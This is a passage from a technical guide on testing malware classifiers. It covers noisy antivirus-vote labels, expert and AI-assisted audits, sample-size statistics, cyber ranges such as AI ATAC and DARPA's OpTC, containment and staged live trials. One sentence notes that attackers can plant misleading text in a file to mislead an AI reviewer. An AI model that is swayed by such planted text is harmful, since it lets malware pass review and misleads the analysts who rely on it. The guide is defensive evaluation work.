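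A product can also influence its own score if its verdict is one of the votes that decide a file's label. Each of its false alarms makes a malicious label more likely, and if the file gets that label, the false alarm counts as a correct detection. Miller and colleagues point out this circularity in their own comparison with antivirus vendors. Testers should leave the product under test out of the vote, along with any product that shares its engine, and should not correct doubtful labels with the classifier's own output. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) leaves its test labels uncleaned for a similar reason, even though a perfect model would then lose points for disagreeing with the wrong ones.

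Labelling samples by a vote among antivirus engines can also penalise an effective defence against adversarial malware. If the defence catches a new sample that most engines miss, the catch counts as a false alarm, so the defence could score worse than the classifier it replaces.

### AI Total and the models Sophos had deployed

The security company Sophos had to judge its models with labels of this kind every day, and *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes the dashboard it built to do so. Sophos labelled files by combining a weighted vote among other vendors with its own information, such as how many customers had the file, how old it was and what it had done in a sandbox. The labels changed as more information arrived, so a model's measured performance could change even when the model had not.

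Engines did not all score the same files, which made comparisons between them unfair. A slider on the dashboard set the minimum share of engines that had to have scored a file for it to count. At 100%, all engines were compared on the same files, but too few files might remain for a reliable result. At 0%, every file counted, and an engine could look good because it had not scored the hard ones. A separate chart showed how much of the data each engine had scanned, and the dashboard put a red border around the results of engines that had scanned too little.

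In one case, the detection rate of the model for Microsoft Office files suddenly dropped. The dashboard showed a surge of malformed Excel files that the model had failed to scan, and its performance was normal when Excel files were excluded. Excluding them helped find the cause, but a pass mark should still count the unscanned files, since the model did not protect customers from them. In another case, the model for PDF files was receiving compressed archives that the software should have unpacked first, and the team fixed the software.

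Sopan and Berlin also report that a model sometimes raises many apparent false alarms because it has found a new threat that the rest of the industry is missing. Their team sent such files to Sophos's threat researchers to check. A trial of an adversarial defence also needs experts to examine every alarm that the vote labels false. Sopan and Berlin were describing a working tool and did not measure how often the labels were wrong.

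### Expert review and random audits

The best evidence about a doubtful file comes from an expert who reverse-engineers it. Microsoft calls this the gold standard, but says that analysts get tired, that different analysts' judgments are hard to compare, and that verdicts can't be checked automatically.

If experts checked a random sample of the runs that the classifier had not flagged, the result would be unbiased, because the classifier would have no influence on which runs got a label. But there is far too little malware to find. Suppose the example company's classifier catches five of the ten malicious runs a day and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 1,000 runs and leaves about 99,000, five of them malicious. If analysts check 1,000 of those at random, they find on average

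1,000 × 5 / 99,000 = 0.05

missed malicious runs. That is one every 20 days, for 167 hours of work a day at ten minutes per check. Many runs are of the same program, so analysts could save time by checking each program once, but they would then overlook programs that turn harmful only on some computers.

According to Prati and de Faria, a random sample needs about ln(1/δ) / p items to have a 1 − δ chance of including at least one from a class with share p. To be 95% sure of finding at least one missed run, analysts would have to check about 59,000 runs. The formula assumes that rare items arrive independently, but malware often comes in waves. In a simulation where two rare classes each made up about 8% of items but arrived in bursts, 58% of the 60-item windows contained none of a given class, compared with less than 1% predicted for independent arrivals.

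Estimating the detection rate takes even more labels than finding one miss. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number grows in inverse proportion to the base rate B. For a margin of w, a random sample of all runs needs

n = 1.96² × D × (1 − D) / (w² × B)

If the detection rate is 50%, estimating it to within ten points takes about 960,000 labelled runs at the company's base rate of 0.01%.

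Reviewers' mistakes are an even bigger problem. Miller and colleagues simulated a reviewer who recognises 90% of malicious files but wrongly calls 5% of benign ones malicious. If such a reviewer checked 1,000 unflagged runs, they would report about 50 missed attacks, when the true average is 0.05. Scaling that result up to all 99,000 unflagged runs would give an estimate of nearly 5,000 misses a day instead of five. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which deals with detectors of attacks on language models, calls a labelling error above the desired false alarm rate "unworkable". In practice, analysts would need to fully reverse engineer every apparent miss before counting it.

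AI reviewers can make checks cheaper, but they also make mistakes. At the 4% false alarm rate that Microsoft measured for Project Ire in 2025, an audit of 1,000 harmless runs would wrongly count 40 as missed malware. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tested reports that language models wrote about malicious files. The reports' descriptions of what the malware could do matched outside evidence in 75% to 96% of cases, but 45% to 56% of the reports claimed too little. *MARS* (2026) points out that an attacker can also put misleading text in a file for the AI reviewer to read.

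Analysts can find more misses if they concentrate on suspicious runs. Suppose a second detector ranks the unflagged runs, and its top 1,000 include three of the five misses. If the analysts check 500 of the top 1,000 and 500 of the other 98,000, they find about 1.5 missed runs a day, 30 times as many as a random audit of the same size. To keep the estimate unbiased, they count each miss from the top group twice, because they checked one in two of those runs, and each miss from the rest 196 times, because they checked one in 196. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method, called stratified sampling, for estimating how many harmful posts a platform misses. A poor ranking makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

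The ranking should come from a detector other than the classifier under test, preferably one that works differently, for example on network traffic. An adversarial sample that beats the classifier gets a low score from it, so a ranking based on that score would put the sample among the 98,000 runs that analysts hardly ever check. Analysts would find one there about every 98 days, and each find would add 196 misses to that day's estimate.

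Reviews are more valuable for training. When Miller and colleagues added 80 reviews a day, detection rose from 72% to 89% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. They chose the highest-scoring files that the system would otherwise have treated as benign, and simulated the reviewer by giving the system each file's later label. Reviews chosen this way provide little information about malware that was missed with a low score, so they can't replace an audit.

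### Seeded samples

Seeding gets around the rarity of malware because testers plant the samples themselves, so they know every label and decide how many to use. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which covers a similar search for rare flaws in tests of AI systems, notes that the precision of a detection-rate estimate depends only on the number of known positives. With 400 seeded samples, the margin of error is about five percentage points, compared with 18 after a month of waiting for malware to appear. How to plant samples without endangering the network is a matter for the trial's design.

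The result of a test with planted attacks applies only to the kinds of attack planted. Zhu and colleagues needed malware that no engine had seen, so they ran two disguising tools on four existing ransomware programs to produce 120 files. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small and biased towards disguised files and ransomware. A detection rate on such a set could be far from the rate on password stealers. Testers can overstate detection by planting old malware that any product recognises, or understate it by planting disguises that no real attacker would bother with.

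Testers can also slip seeded samples, some known to be malicious and some known to be benign, into the analysts' queue to measure how often the analysts get each kind wrong and correct the audit accordingly. The company could use seeded samples for adversarial malware, later verdicts for ordinary malware and expert review for every alarm.

### How many runs and attacks a trial needs

False alarms are easier to count than misses because analysts examine every alarm. If F is the false alarm rate, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign runs is (1 − F)^n. That chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n. A trial with no false alarms therefore gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%, a trial needs about 30,000 benign runs with no false alarms.

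A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.005%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a false alarm. A test with a larger sample that allows a few false alarms is fairer, and the example company collects 100,000 runs a day.

Comparing detection rates takes many attacks. Suppose an old classifier detects 50% of adversarial samples and a new one 60%, and the testers use a separate set of attacks for each. Each set is one arm of the test. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of noticing one that does. With d for the difference and p for the average of the two rates, each arm needs

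n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p at 0.55 and d at 0.1, this gives about 390 attacks per arm, or 780 in total. At one adversarial run a day, the company would need more than two years to collect them. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 1,560 attacks per arm. Adversarial training added only one to six points in Montaruli and colleagues' live comparisons on Python packages, so a company that relied on naturally occurring attacks would probably never notice such a gain.

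### Runs on one computer and variants of one file

These formulas assume that runs are independent, but runs on one computer are not, because the same person uses the same programs with the same settings. If a classifier wrongly flags an accountant's spreadsheet add-in on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs on one computer are no more alike than runs on different computers and 1 if they are identical. If each computer contributes m runs and the correlation is r, the runs are worth only as much as

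effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In ten days, the company's 5,000 computers produce a million runs, or 200 per computer. With a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 10.95, and the million runs count as about 91,000 independent runs. If the measured false alarm rate is 0.02%, the margin of error is about 0.009 percentage points instead of 0.003. The true rate could be as low as 0.011% or as high as 0.029%, so the trial could not show that the classifier meets the pass mark of 0.02%.

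Running the trial for longer would hardly help. After 30 days, the three million runs would count as only about 97,000 independent runs. However long the trial lasted, that count could not exceed 100,000, the number of computers divided by the correlation. Adding computers would help much more. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and testers should estimate it from their own data before they set the length of the trial. They should also watch for programs that run on many computers, since one faulty verdict on a widely used update could cause thousands of false alarms in an hour.

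Attacks can resemble each other even more closely than runs do. If an attacker's tool produces 200 versions of one malicious file, a classifier may catch or miss all of them, depending on whether it recognises something they share. The claim about the adversarially trained classifier allowed 200 versions of each of 400 files. The claim counts original files because the 80,000 altered files represent at most 400 independent attacks.

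Zhu and colleagues' 120 ransomware files would count as about eight independent samples if detection results for versions of the same program had a correlation of 0.5, and as four if the engines treated all versions alike. The original files may also be related. Ten families account for 52% of the samples in AndroTruth, and 12 families account for 34% of the malware in EMBER2024, even though Joyce and colleagues had removed near-duplicates within each week. Testers should therefore limit how many files they take from each family and use the number of families to judge how strong a conclusion the result can support.

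### Pairing two classifiers and randomising computers

Testers need far fewer attacks if both classifiers score the same ones. Attacks that both catch or both miss say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If u is the share of attacks on which the classifiers disagree, the total number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × u / d²

Suppose 12% of the attacks are caught only by the new classifier and 2% only by the old one. The difference is still ten points, but the testers need about 110 attacks instead of 780. If the two verdicts were unrelated, the classifiers would disagree on half the attacks, and the paired test would need about 390.

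In Montaruli and colleagues' 80-day comparison on PyPI, both versions of their detector scored the same packages. The defended version found 12 malicious packages that the undefended one missed, and missed eight that the undefended one found. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the defence helped, even before allowing for related packages.

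Pairing also eases the labelling problem. Testers can run both classifiers in shadow mode on a live network, logging their verdicts without acting on them. Analysts can examine any run on which the classifiers disagree, because one of them will have raised an alarm. The gain in detections is the number of malicious runs that only the new classifier flagged minus the number that only the old one flagged, so analysts do not need to know how many attacks both missed. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), which compares systems that listen for a spoken keyword, makes the same point and adds that estimating each system's absolute error rate also requires labels for cases on which they agree.

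Shadow mode can't show how much harm a classifier prevents, because it blocks nothing. Once the classifiers start blocking programs, they can no longer score the same events, because a program that one classifier stops leaves an incomplete trace for the other. The testers therefore have to divide the network between the classifiers.

Testers should assign each computer to one classifier at random and keep it there for the whole trial. Assigning individual files at random would let one classifier affect the other's results. An attack often uses several files, and if the old classifier blocks the first one, the rest never reach the new classifier. A false alarm from one classifier may also lead a user to stop running other programs, which changes the files that both classifiers receive. Even when each computer uses only one classifier, malware that spreads between computers can let one classifier's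 decisions affect computers that use the other. If that is likely, testers should randomise whole offices, although this leaves fewer independent units.

Seeded attacks should also go to as many computers as possible. With one attack per computer, the 50% against 60% comparison needs about 390 computers per arm. With ten per computer and a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 570 attacks on 57 computers per arm. The second design is easier to run but covers a much narrower range of users and settings. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises researchers to state the population to which a result generalises. If the computers were all in accounting, that population would be the company's accountants. To generalise to the whole network, the testers would need to draw the computers at random from it.

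## Building a realistic test network

One of the sample pass marks allows ransomware to encrypt at most 100 files before the security software blocks it. No offline test can check this, and no company would run ransomware on its employees' computers. It can instead use a test network, or cyber range, which is an isolated copy of a working network. The malware and the security software there are real, but the employees and the internet are simulated, so the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

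### Recordings, sandboxes and test networks

A test network can take months to build, and some claims need only a recording or a single sandbox.

| Environment | What is real | What is missing or imitated | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording of a live network | What users and programs did | Any reaction to the product, since a block does not change the rest of the recording | Detection and false alarm rates on the recorded events |
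| Single sandbox | The malware, the security software and one machine | Users, other computers and usually the internet | Whether and how fast the product detects a file, and the harm to that machine |
| Full test network | The malware, the complete defence and the connections between machines | Users, their habits and the internet | Whether the defence stops an attack at any stage, and how far the attack spreads |

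*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for network traffic. Real traffic is the most realistic, but traffic generated by scripted machines or algorithms is easier to collect and adapt, and its labels are more reliable. A recording of the company's own endpoints is therefore the best basis for estimating the false alarm rate, and a test network is the best place to observe an attack.

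The test environment can also affect which detector looks best. Le compares careful studies that rank intrusion-detection algorithms differently. Decision trees came first in one, with 99.9% accuracy, and different neural networks came first in two others. Le argues that differences in test design explain these conflicting rankings better than the algorithms do.

### Copying the machines and their users

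Researchers have described two American cyber ranges in enough detail to show how to build one. For *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial malware detectors on the National Cyber Range. In *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning*, Nichols, Spakes and colleagues (2022) describe the range they built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for AI ATAC, a US Navy-sponsored series of contests between security products.

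The example company would start with an inventory of its live network. It could then copy a random 400 of its 5,000 computers rather than all of them, giving each copy the same version of Windows, installed programs, settings and user rights as the original. It also needs copies of the servers for email, shared files and logins. The copies can be virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Nichols and colleagues could run about 50 virtual Windows machines on each physical server before performance suffered, so 400 would take about eight servers.

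Test machines tend to be simpler than the computers they copy. Nichols and colleagues switched off Windows services that their tests did not need so that the machines would start faster. Bridges and colleagues gave each Windows machine one processor core and four gigabytes of memory, the minimum it needed. Such machines can be used to test whether a product detects a file, but testing against the pass marks for delay and computing load requires copies with the same resources as the employees' computers.

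The next step is to simulate the users. On the National Cyber Range, software on every client browsed websites, answered emails, wrote Office documents, moved files to and from shared folders and ran a list of harmless programs. It was a tenth as active outside 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. For the second AI ATAC contest, Nichols and colleagues combined about 400 such machines with recorded traffic from a real network with more than 1,000 users, at an average of 1.25 gigabits per second. They scattered the machines' addresses among those in the recorded traffic so that a detector could not learn to recognise the machines by address.

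Scripted routines rarely include the legitimate work that causes false alarms. Canale found that false alarms in production come mostly from activities that resemble an attack, and it adds such activities to a simulated network. These activities include engineers responding to an incident, nightly backups that read large amounts of data, the launch of a new service, and harmless programs that nobody has run before. Each has its own label, so the tester can trace every false alarm to a cause. The example company could collect similar cases from its analysts' closed alarms and repeat them on the test network.

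### The defences, the imitation internet and the logs

The test network should have the same layers of defence as the live one, with the same settings. Vendors helped Bridges and colleagues configure the products. The researchers then checked that each product gave the same verdicts on a set of test files before and after they moved it to the test range. They set the products to raise alarms without blocking anything, so that every product could examine every file. To test all the layers together, the company should also run the attacks with blocking on.

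Cloud services are harder to include in a test network. The AI ATAC rules barred products from sending files out for analysis, partly to keep the new malware samples secret, so the contest could not test a product that depends on its vendor's cloud. The company can ask the vendor for a copy of the service that runs inside the test network. Otherwise, it should limit its claims to how the product performs without the cloud.

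Much malware does nothing until it has contacted a server. The testers therefore provide imitation websites, mail servers and address look-ups inside the test network, and direct all outgoing connections to them. On the Oak Ridge range, a single machine supplies these basic services and records the connections the software under test tries to make. An imitation may not give the reply a program needs, so some malware will still do nothing.

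After each attack, the testers restore the machines from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's complete state, so that one infection doesn't affect the next result. Nichols and colleagues restored machines from snapshots held in memory, which was much faster than reloading them from disk. But some detectors need weeks of normal activity to learn what is unusual, and a machine restored every few minutes doesn't build up that history. For these detectors, the testers should run the whole network without attacks for several weeks and then take the snapshot.

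Finally, the testers need records from every machine, the network and each product, with matching clocks. Time synchronisation was the most troublesome service on the Oak Ridge range. Windows does not normally adjust its clock in the first minute after starting, and clocks ran slow when the servers were overloaded, so the researchers had to correct some timestamps afterwards. They also gave the test machines extra network cards to keep the recording traffic separate from the traffic the detectors examined. The virtualisation software tended to pass data directly between machines on the same server, where the detectors could not observe it, so the researchers had to route it through a physical switch.

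More detailed logs need much more storage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) has published data from small simulated business networks, each with two weeks of activity. One network with 22 workstations produced 14 gigabytes. Another, with 10 workstations and more detailed logging, produced 13 gigabytes, about twice as much per workstation.

### Four commercial detectors on the National Cyber Range

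Bridges and colleagues ran their test for an organisation that wanted to know whether machine-learning detectors were worth buying. They chose two endpoint products, one based on signatures and one on machine learning, and two network-level products that extract files from traffic. One network product examines files without running them (static), and the other also runs them in a sandbox (dynamic). The vendors agreed to the test on condition that the researchers kept the products anonymous.

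The researchers sent 3,536 files to the simulated users, of which 2,554 (72%) were malicious. Most of the malware was public, but 403 of the malicious programs were made for the test, so no vendor could have had them before.

| Detector | All malware detected | New programs detected | False alarm rate | Simulated first-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, signatures | 34% | 3.5% | 0% | $2.10 million |
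| Endpoint, machine learning | 34% | 49% | 3.0% | $2.39 million |
| Network, static | 55% | 40% | 6.4% | $2.18 million |
| Network, dynamic | 54% | 55% | 0.7% | $2.28 million |

Together, the four products detected about two thirds of the malware. Their precision was 96% or more, but Bridges and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.16% of files on real networks are malicious. At that base rate, the precision of the static network product would fall to about 9%.

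The signature product raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 982 benign files because each one took up to two minutes. By the rule of three, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 false alarms a day at the example company.

Bridges and colleagues also used the test network to send 200 of the malicious files over several routes, and found a weakness that a single sandbox would have missed. The dynamic network product detected 145 of the files as web downloads and 180 as email attachments, but none as files shared between computers. The static product detected 156 as web downloads and 38 as shared files. An attack that spread inside the company by file sharing would therefore have escaped most of this protection.

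The two network products took 15 seconds and 1,039 seconds on average to raise an alarm. In a later experiment, the researchers added traffic from a real network and spread more than 2,000 malicious files over a few hours. The median times were under one second and 258 seconds. The vendors had updated the products by then, but the researchers attribute some of the difference to sending compressed files more slowly, because the products took a long time to unpack them. A test can therefore make a product look slow by delivering malware faster than real attackers would.

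To weigh speed against accuracy, Bridges and colleagues simulated what each product would cost an organisation with 1,000 computers in its first year:

cost = purchase and running costs + N × (1 − B) × b + N × B × m

Here N is the number of files a year (125,000), B is the base rate (1.16%), and b and m are the average costs that the product incurred per benign and per malicious file in the test. Each alarm costs about $70 of an analyst's time, and each real attack that the product detects costs another $280 for the response. A missed attack costs $2,000. If an alarm comes after t minutes, the attack has already done damage of

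2,000 × 2^(−(15/t)²) dollars

The cost is almost nothing after four minutes, $1,000 after 15 minutes and about $1,190 after 17 minutes (1,039 seconds). The year would cost $2.94 million with no detector and $0.55 million with a perfect one. The signature product cost the least because it was fairly fast and raised no false alarms. The products with machine learning did better when the researchers assumed that new and unusual malware was more common and did far more damage.

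The ranking also depends on the base rate, the share of files that are malicious. False alarms from the endpoint product with machine learning cost $2.07 per benign file, and the product saved about $560 per malicious file. Ignoring the licence fee, it saves money only if more than about one file in 270 is malicious. At the example company's base rate of one in 10,000, the false alarms would cost about 37 times as much as the product saved. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary files, because the benign files tested included utilities that another research tool had often mistaken for malware.

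### The Navy's AI ATAC contests

The first contest, *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), used many more files, 100,000 in total. Half were malicious, and the mix of file types was about the same as on VirusTotal. The contest tested four endpoint products that used machine learning, two that used signatures, one network-level detector and one stand-alone algorithm from a security company.

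In each trial, a program started a fresh virtual machine with the product installed, delivered one file and waited about 90 seconds. It then opened the file, waited about another 90 seconds and closed the machine. Running the 800,000 trials one at a time would have taken about four and a half years. The researchers ran about 2,000 machines at once and finished testing each product in about 15 hours.

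| Detectors | All malware detected | Public Windows malware detected | New Windows malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four endpoint products, machine learning | 45–51% | 60–88% | 28–46% |
| Two endpoint products, signatures | 49% and 65% | 68% and 77% | about 4% |
| Network-level detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Stand-alone algorithm | 60% | 94% | 60% |

The overall detection rates are lower than those for public Windows programs partly because some products ignore other file types. One product detected 79% of malicious Windows programs but none of the malicious PDF files, which a company would have missed if it had tested only Windows programs.

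With 50,000 benign files, the contest could measure much lower false alarm rates than the earlier test. The rates ranged from about 0.01% to 0.7%, which would mean 10 to 700 false alarms a day at the example company. But the benign files came from popular download sites, and such software is less likely to cause false alarms than a company's own tools.

A signature product came first in this cost model too, because it had the highest detection rate of the six endpoint products. Bridges and colleagues estimate that the machine-learning products would overtake it if 1% of malware were new and each such file could cause about $35,500 of damage instead of $1,000. They also think their totals are too high, because the model assumes that a single computer receives about 580 malicious files a year and that every one is new to the network. A real product would block a file everywhere once it had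 recognised it.

Although the contest ran on a cyber range, each trial involved one file on one machine, so its results support the same claims as a sandbox test. The machines had no users or internet connection, and malware could not spread. The researchers also made little effort to ensure that the malware ran properly, which they acknowledge may have affected the results. The contest is stronger evidence about how well defences recognise files than about how well they recognise behaviour.

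The second contest came much closer to a full test network. About a dozen network intrusion detectors received identical copies of the traffic at the same time. Professional testers and automated tools attacked vulnerable machines. They used some techniques the detectors had never encountered and made some attacks more obvious than others. In some tests, the researchers quadrupled the background traffic to see whether the detectors missed more attacks. Most detectors needed several weeks of ordinary traffic beforehand, and during that time the machines the attackers would later use had to behave like all the others.

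### DARPA's OpTC recording

If the builders of a test network publish the data they recorded, other researchers can use it too. One of the largest published recordings is OpTC, from the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, the project ran in 2019 on the National Cyber Range to test whether DARPA's detection technology could scale to 1,000 computers. Scripts on the Windows clients edited documents, handled email and browsed the web. On three days, a red team, which attacks a network to test it, broke into randomly chosen machines and attacked others from there.

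The recording contains over 17 billion events from about 500 computers, according to *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023). It begins on 16 September with benign activity, and the attacks follow on 23 to 25 September. Researchers can therefore train a detector on benign activity and test it on a later period with attacks, which is how a company would use one.

The recording has serious flaws, and DARPA warned that it was "practically guaranteed to be imperfect". In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) found errors in the records of about 8.6 million processes, or 40% of the total. Many of these errors linked an event to the wrong process. The researchers' corrections took a month to compute and cut the share of erroneous events from 4.2% to 1.6%, but barely changed the scores of the three detectors they tested.

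The choice of labels made a much bigger difference. On one attacked computer, a detector called Flash had a precision of 0.13 and a detection rate of 0.95 with the labels its developers used. With the labels Majorczyk and colleagues made, its precision was 0.98 and its detection rate 0.73. They also found six undocumented clients that connected to the attackers' server in much the same way as the known victims. The published data has no endpoint records for these six clients.

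Majorczyk and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a realistic test network publish its full configuration, the attackers' tools and commands, and a description and evaluation of how they produced the normal activity. The company should keep the same records for its own test network, even if it never publishes them, because without them it cannot resolve a disputed label a year later.

### Whetstones and a defence that removes programs

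The detectors in OpTC only recorded activity, so the recording can't show what happens when a defence intervenes. To study this, Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built a small laboratory that tests a behavioural detector against malware that adapts to it. The laboratory has eight virtual machines copied from one image, on a network with no route to any other network.

The defence can be set to one of five levels. The lowest has no defence, the next two record increasing detail about what programs do, the fourth adds automatic responses, and the highest adds a patrol that searches for suspicious programs every 90 seconds and terminates them. Repeating an attack at each level shows how much each layer contributes. After the first round, Luo added an identity check before every termination, because routine system activity can have the same regular rhythm as the malware.

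Luo also registered experiments in advance, specifying the hypothesis, settings, measures and success criterion, and logged every round, including failures. Success or failure depends on what happened on the machines, such as whether a program survived, not on a score the experimenter assigned.

The detector flagged 93% of the malware's events. Its first version, trained on a single computer, also flagged 92% of harmless events on a machine it had not been trained on. After Luo trained it on several machines and set a separate threshold for each one, that rate fell to 3.84%. The last version still had a false alarm rate of 25% over all benign data.

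Luo then tested the same method on OpTC, training the detector on data from 12 clients on 16 September and setting its threshold on benign data from that period. The detector found about 82% of the attack events on the first attack day, 65% and 87% on two targeted computers on the second, and 42% and 23% on the third. The false alarm rate on machines the attackers had not touched rose from 0% in the training period to between 5% and 24% a week later. Each machine had about 30,000 events in the training data, so a 5% rate would mean roughly 1,500 flagged events per machine a day.

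Luo attributes the rise in false alarms to drift over time, but that explains only part of it, since the rate was highest on the first attack day, at 23% to 24%, and had dropped to about 5% by the third. Differences between days or between machines probably also matter. Even with scripted users, a test that ended on the first day would have shown no false alarms.

The 93% detection rate deserves more caution because Luo built both the detector and the malware. The rate also counts events, so it does not show what share of attacks the detector would stop.

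### Comparing the test network with the live one

Realism is something testers can measure. Before any attack, they can run the test network for a week with the same recording software as the live network and compare the two sets of records. One simple comparison covers the programs that run. If p is a program's share of all runs on the test network and q its share on the live network, then

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

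summed over all programs. The distance is 0 if the mix is identical and 1 if the networks have no programs in common. Two weeks on the live network will also differ, so the testers need that distance for comparison. If two live weeks are 0.1 apart and the test network is 0.5 from both, it lacks much of the company's software.

A second check concerns timing, because scripts repeat themselves. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, use autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles itself after a delay. If x is the number of times a program starts in each minute, and x̄ is its average, the autocorrelation at a delay of k minutes is

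r(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(x(t + k) − x̄) / Σ (x(t) − x̄)²

A script that opens a browser every ten minutes produces a high value at k = 10, which a person's browsing would not. Liu and colleagues also measure the share of the attackers' behaviour that had already appeared in benign activity. On several public datasets, including OpTC, they found that artificial background activity greatly increased the share of harmless activity that detectors classified correctly, and that conspicuous attacks raised detection rates.

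Test machines should also differ from one another as much as live machines do. Testers can measure this with the compression distance that Kaya and colleagues used, by comparing traces of the same program on pairs of test machines and on pairs of live ones.

The most direct way to check the test network's realism is to run the company's current classifier on both networks. If its false alarm rate is 0.02% on the live network and 0.002% on the test network, the test network lacks whatever causes nine in ten of the false alarms. Multiplying the new classifier's test rate by ten would not be a safe correction, because the new classifier may raise false alarms on different programs from the current one.

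The table lists signs that a test network is not realistic enough.

| Sign | Effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little odd benign software | False alarm rate too low | Add in-house tools, installers, backups and administrators' scripts |
| Identical machines | Results look more certain than they are | Copy randomly chosen live computers, with their differences |
| Malware that stays idle | Behavioural detection rate unreliable | Run each sample with the defences off and check that it does harm |
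| Vendors who tune their products for the test | Detection rate too high, or false alarm rate too low | Freeze the products before the test, and keep the files and network layout secret |

Benign activity in published datasets is often too uniform. *Facade* (2024), a paper on detecting employees who misuse their access, criticises a widely used dataset whose creators generated benign activity by random sampling. The researchers observed far more varied behaviour in a large real company and warn that testing on such data may underestimate false alarms. In Luo's comparison of three detectors, all had a false alarm rate of almost zero, partly because the benign activity was so uniform.

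Identical machines reduce the effective sample size, as correlated runs on one computer do. If all 400 test machines were built from the same image, a faulty verdict on one preinstalled program would appear 400 times.

Malware that stays idle during a test can make a defence look worse or better than it is. If a behavioural classifier ignores a program that did nothing, the test counts a miss even though no attack happened. If the static classifier flags the file, the test counts a success, though the file might not have worked on a real computer either. Malware can also stay idle because it detects that it is running in a virtual machine. Testers should report how many samples they dropped for staying idle, since the malware that does run may be easier to detect.

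Vendors can tune a product to the test network without intending to cheat, because they normally adjust products to the network where they install them. The AI ATAC organisers required products to arrive fully trained and blocked updates after the submission date. They also tried to remove any accidental clues that could distinguish malicious from benign test items. The example company can go further by letting vendors adjust their products on one part of the test network and running the attacks on another part with different machines and software.

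### Safe containment

A realistic test network runs working malware, so it needs barriers that hold even if the testers make a mistake. Nichols and colleagues kept the Oak Ridge range separate from the laboratory's corporate network. The two buildings that house the range share a dedicated fibre line, and a single machine controls the range's internet connection, so the researchers could download software during setup and disconnect before running malware. Luo used two barriers, a network with no route out and a firewall that drops all traffic in both directions, so that one configuration mistake would not release anything.

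If the test machines send their logs over a second network, malware could use that network to escape, so it should end at a server that accepts the logs and has no connection to the company's other systems. Live traffic should enter the test network only as a one-way copy, and the company should first remove employees' personal data from the copy.

Before introducing any malware, testers can run a harmless program on several machines to try to contact outside addresses, the company's own servers and the recording system's management pages. Every attempt should fail and be logged as a failure. Testers should repeat the check after each change to the network. Even carefully built test networks can have gaps, as the setup error in AISI's simulated company network showed.

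Bridges and colleagues kept their new malware samples away from any system with internet access, which prevented leaks and stopped vendors from obtaining the files before the test. For the same reasons, testers should not upload such samples to VirusTotal. They should keep an inventory, encrypt stored samples and delete copies they no longer need. Captured traffic and memory dumps may contain working malware, so they need the same protection. Snapshots restore only virtual machines, so testers have to erase any physical computer before it leaves the range.

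The *Documents* page of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) lists further guidance for such experiments, including 2009 documents on creating and validating samples, 2010 guidelines on testing for false positives, and a framework for evaluating sandboxes that AMTSO updated in September 2026.

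## Running a trial inside a working network

A test network can show whether a defence stops an attack, but it relies on scripted users and copies of programs. Only a trial on the live network can show how the defence copes with the company's own employees and software. Such a trial is riskier than the earlier tests because a faulty classifier could stop thousands of people from working, and careless testers could infect the network. Testers therefore run the trial in stages, and write down beforehand the condition for moving on from each stage and how to reverse it.

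For the example company with 5,000 computers, the plan for the adversarially trained classifier might be as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Rollback plan |
|---|---|---|
| Written permission and scope | The owner of every affected system has signed, and someone on duty can halt the trial at any hour | Nothing to undo; narrow the scope until the owners agree |
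| Privacy review | Reviewers approve what the company records, who reads it and when the company deletes it | Stop recording and delete the data |
| Shadow mode | After 30 days, false alarms, delay, computing load and lost telemetry meet their pass marks | Remove the new classifier; the old one has protected the network throughout |
| Harmless stand-ins | Every stand-in reaches the security software, and every alarm reaches an analyst | Delete the stand-ins, using an inventory |
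| Live malware on isolated machines | The product meets its detection marks, and the testers can account for every sample | Erase the machines |
| Blocking on 50 computers | Two weeks without a crash, and staff restore any wrongly blocked program within 30 minutes | Return to logging only and release quarantined files |
| Wider release to 500, 2,500 and 5,000 computers | A week at each size without a crash or a jump in false alarms | Return the group to the old classifier and repair any computer that cannot start |

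### Permission and privacy

The testers need written permission from the owner of each system that a sample or a block could affect. The company's own signature is rarely enough, because a provider may run its email, a cloud company may hold its files, and its contract with the security vendor may forbid some tests. The permission lists the systems, the dates, the types of sample and the people who can halt the trial without asking anyone else.

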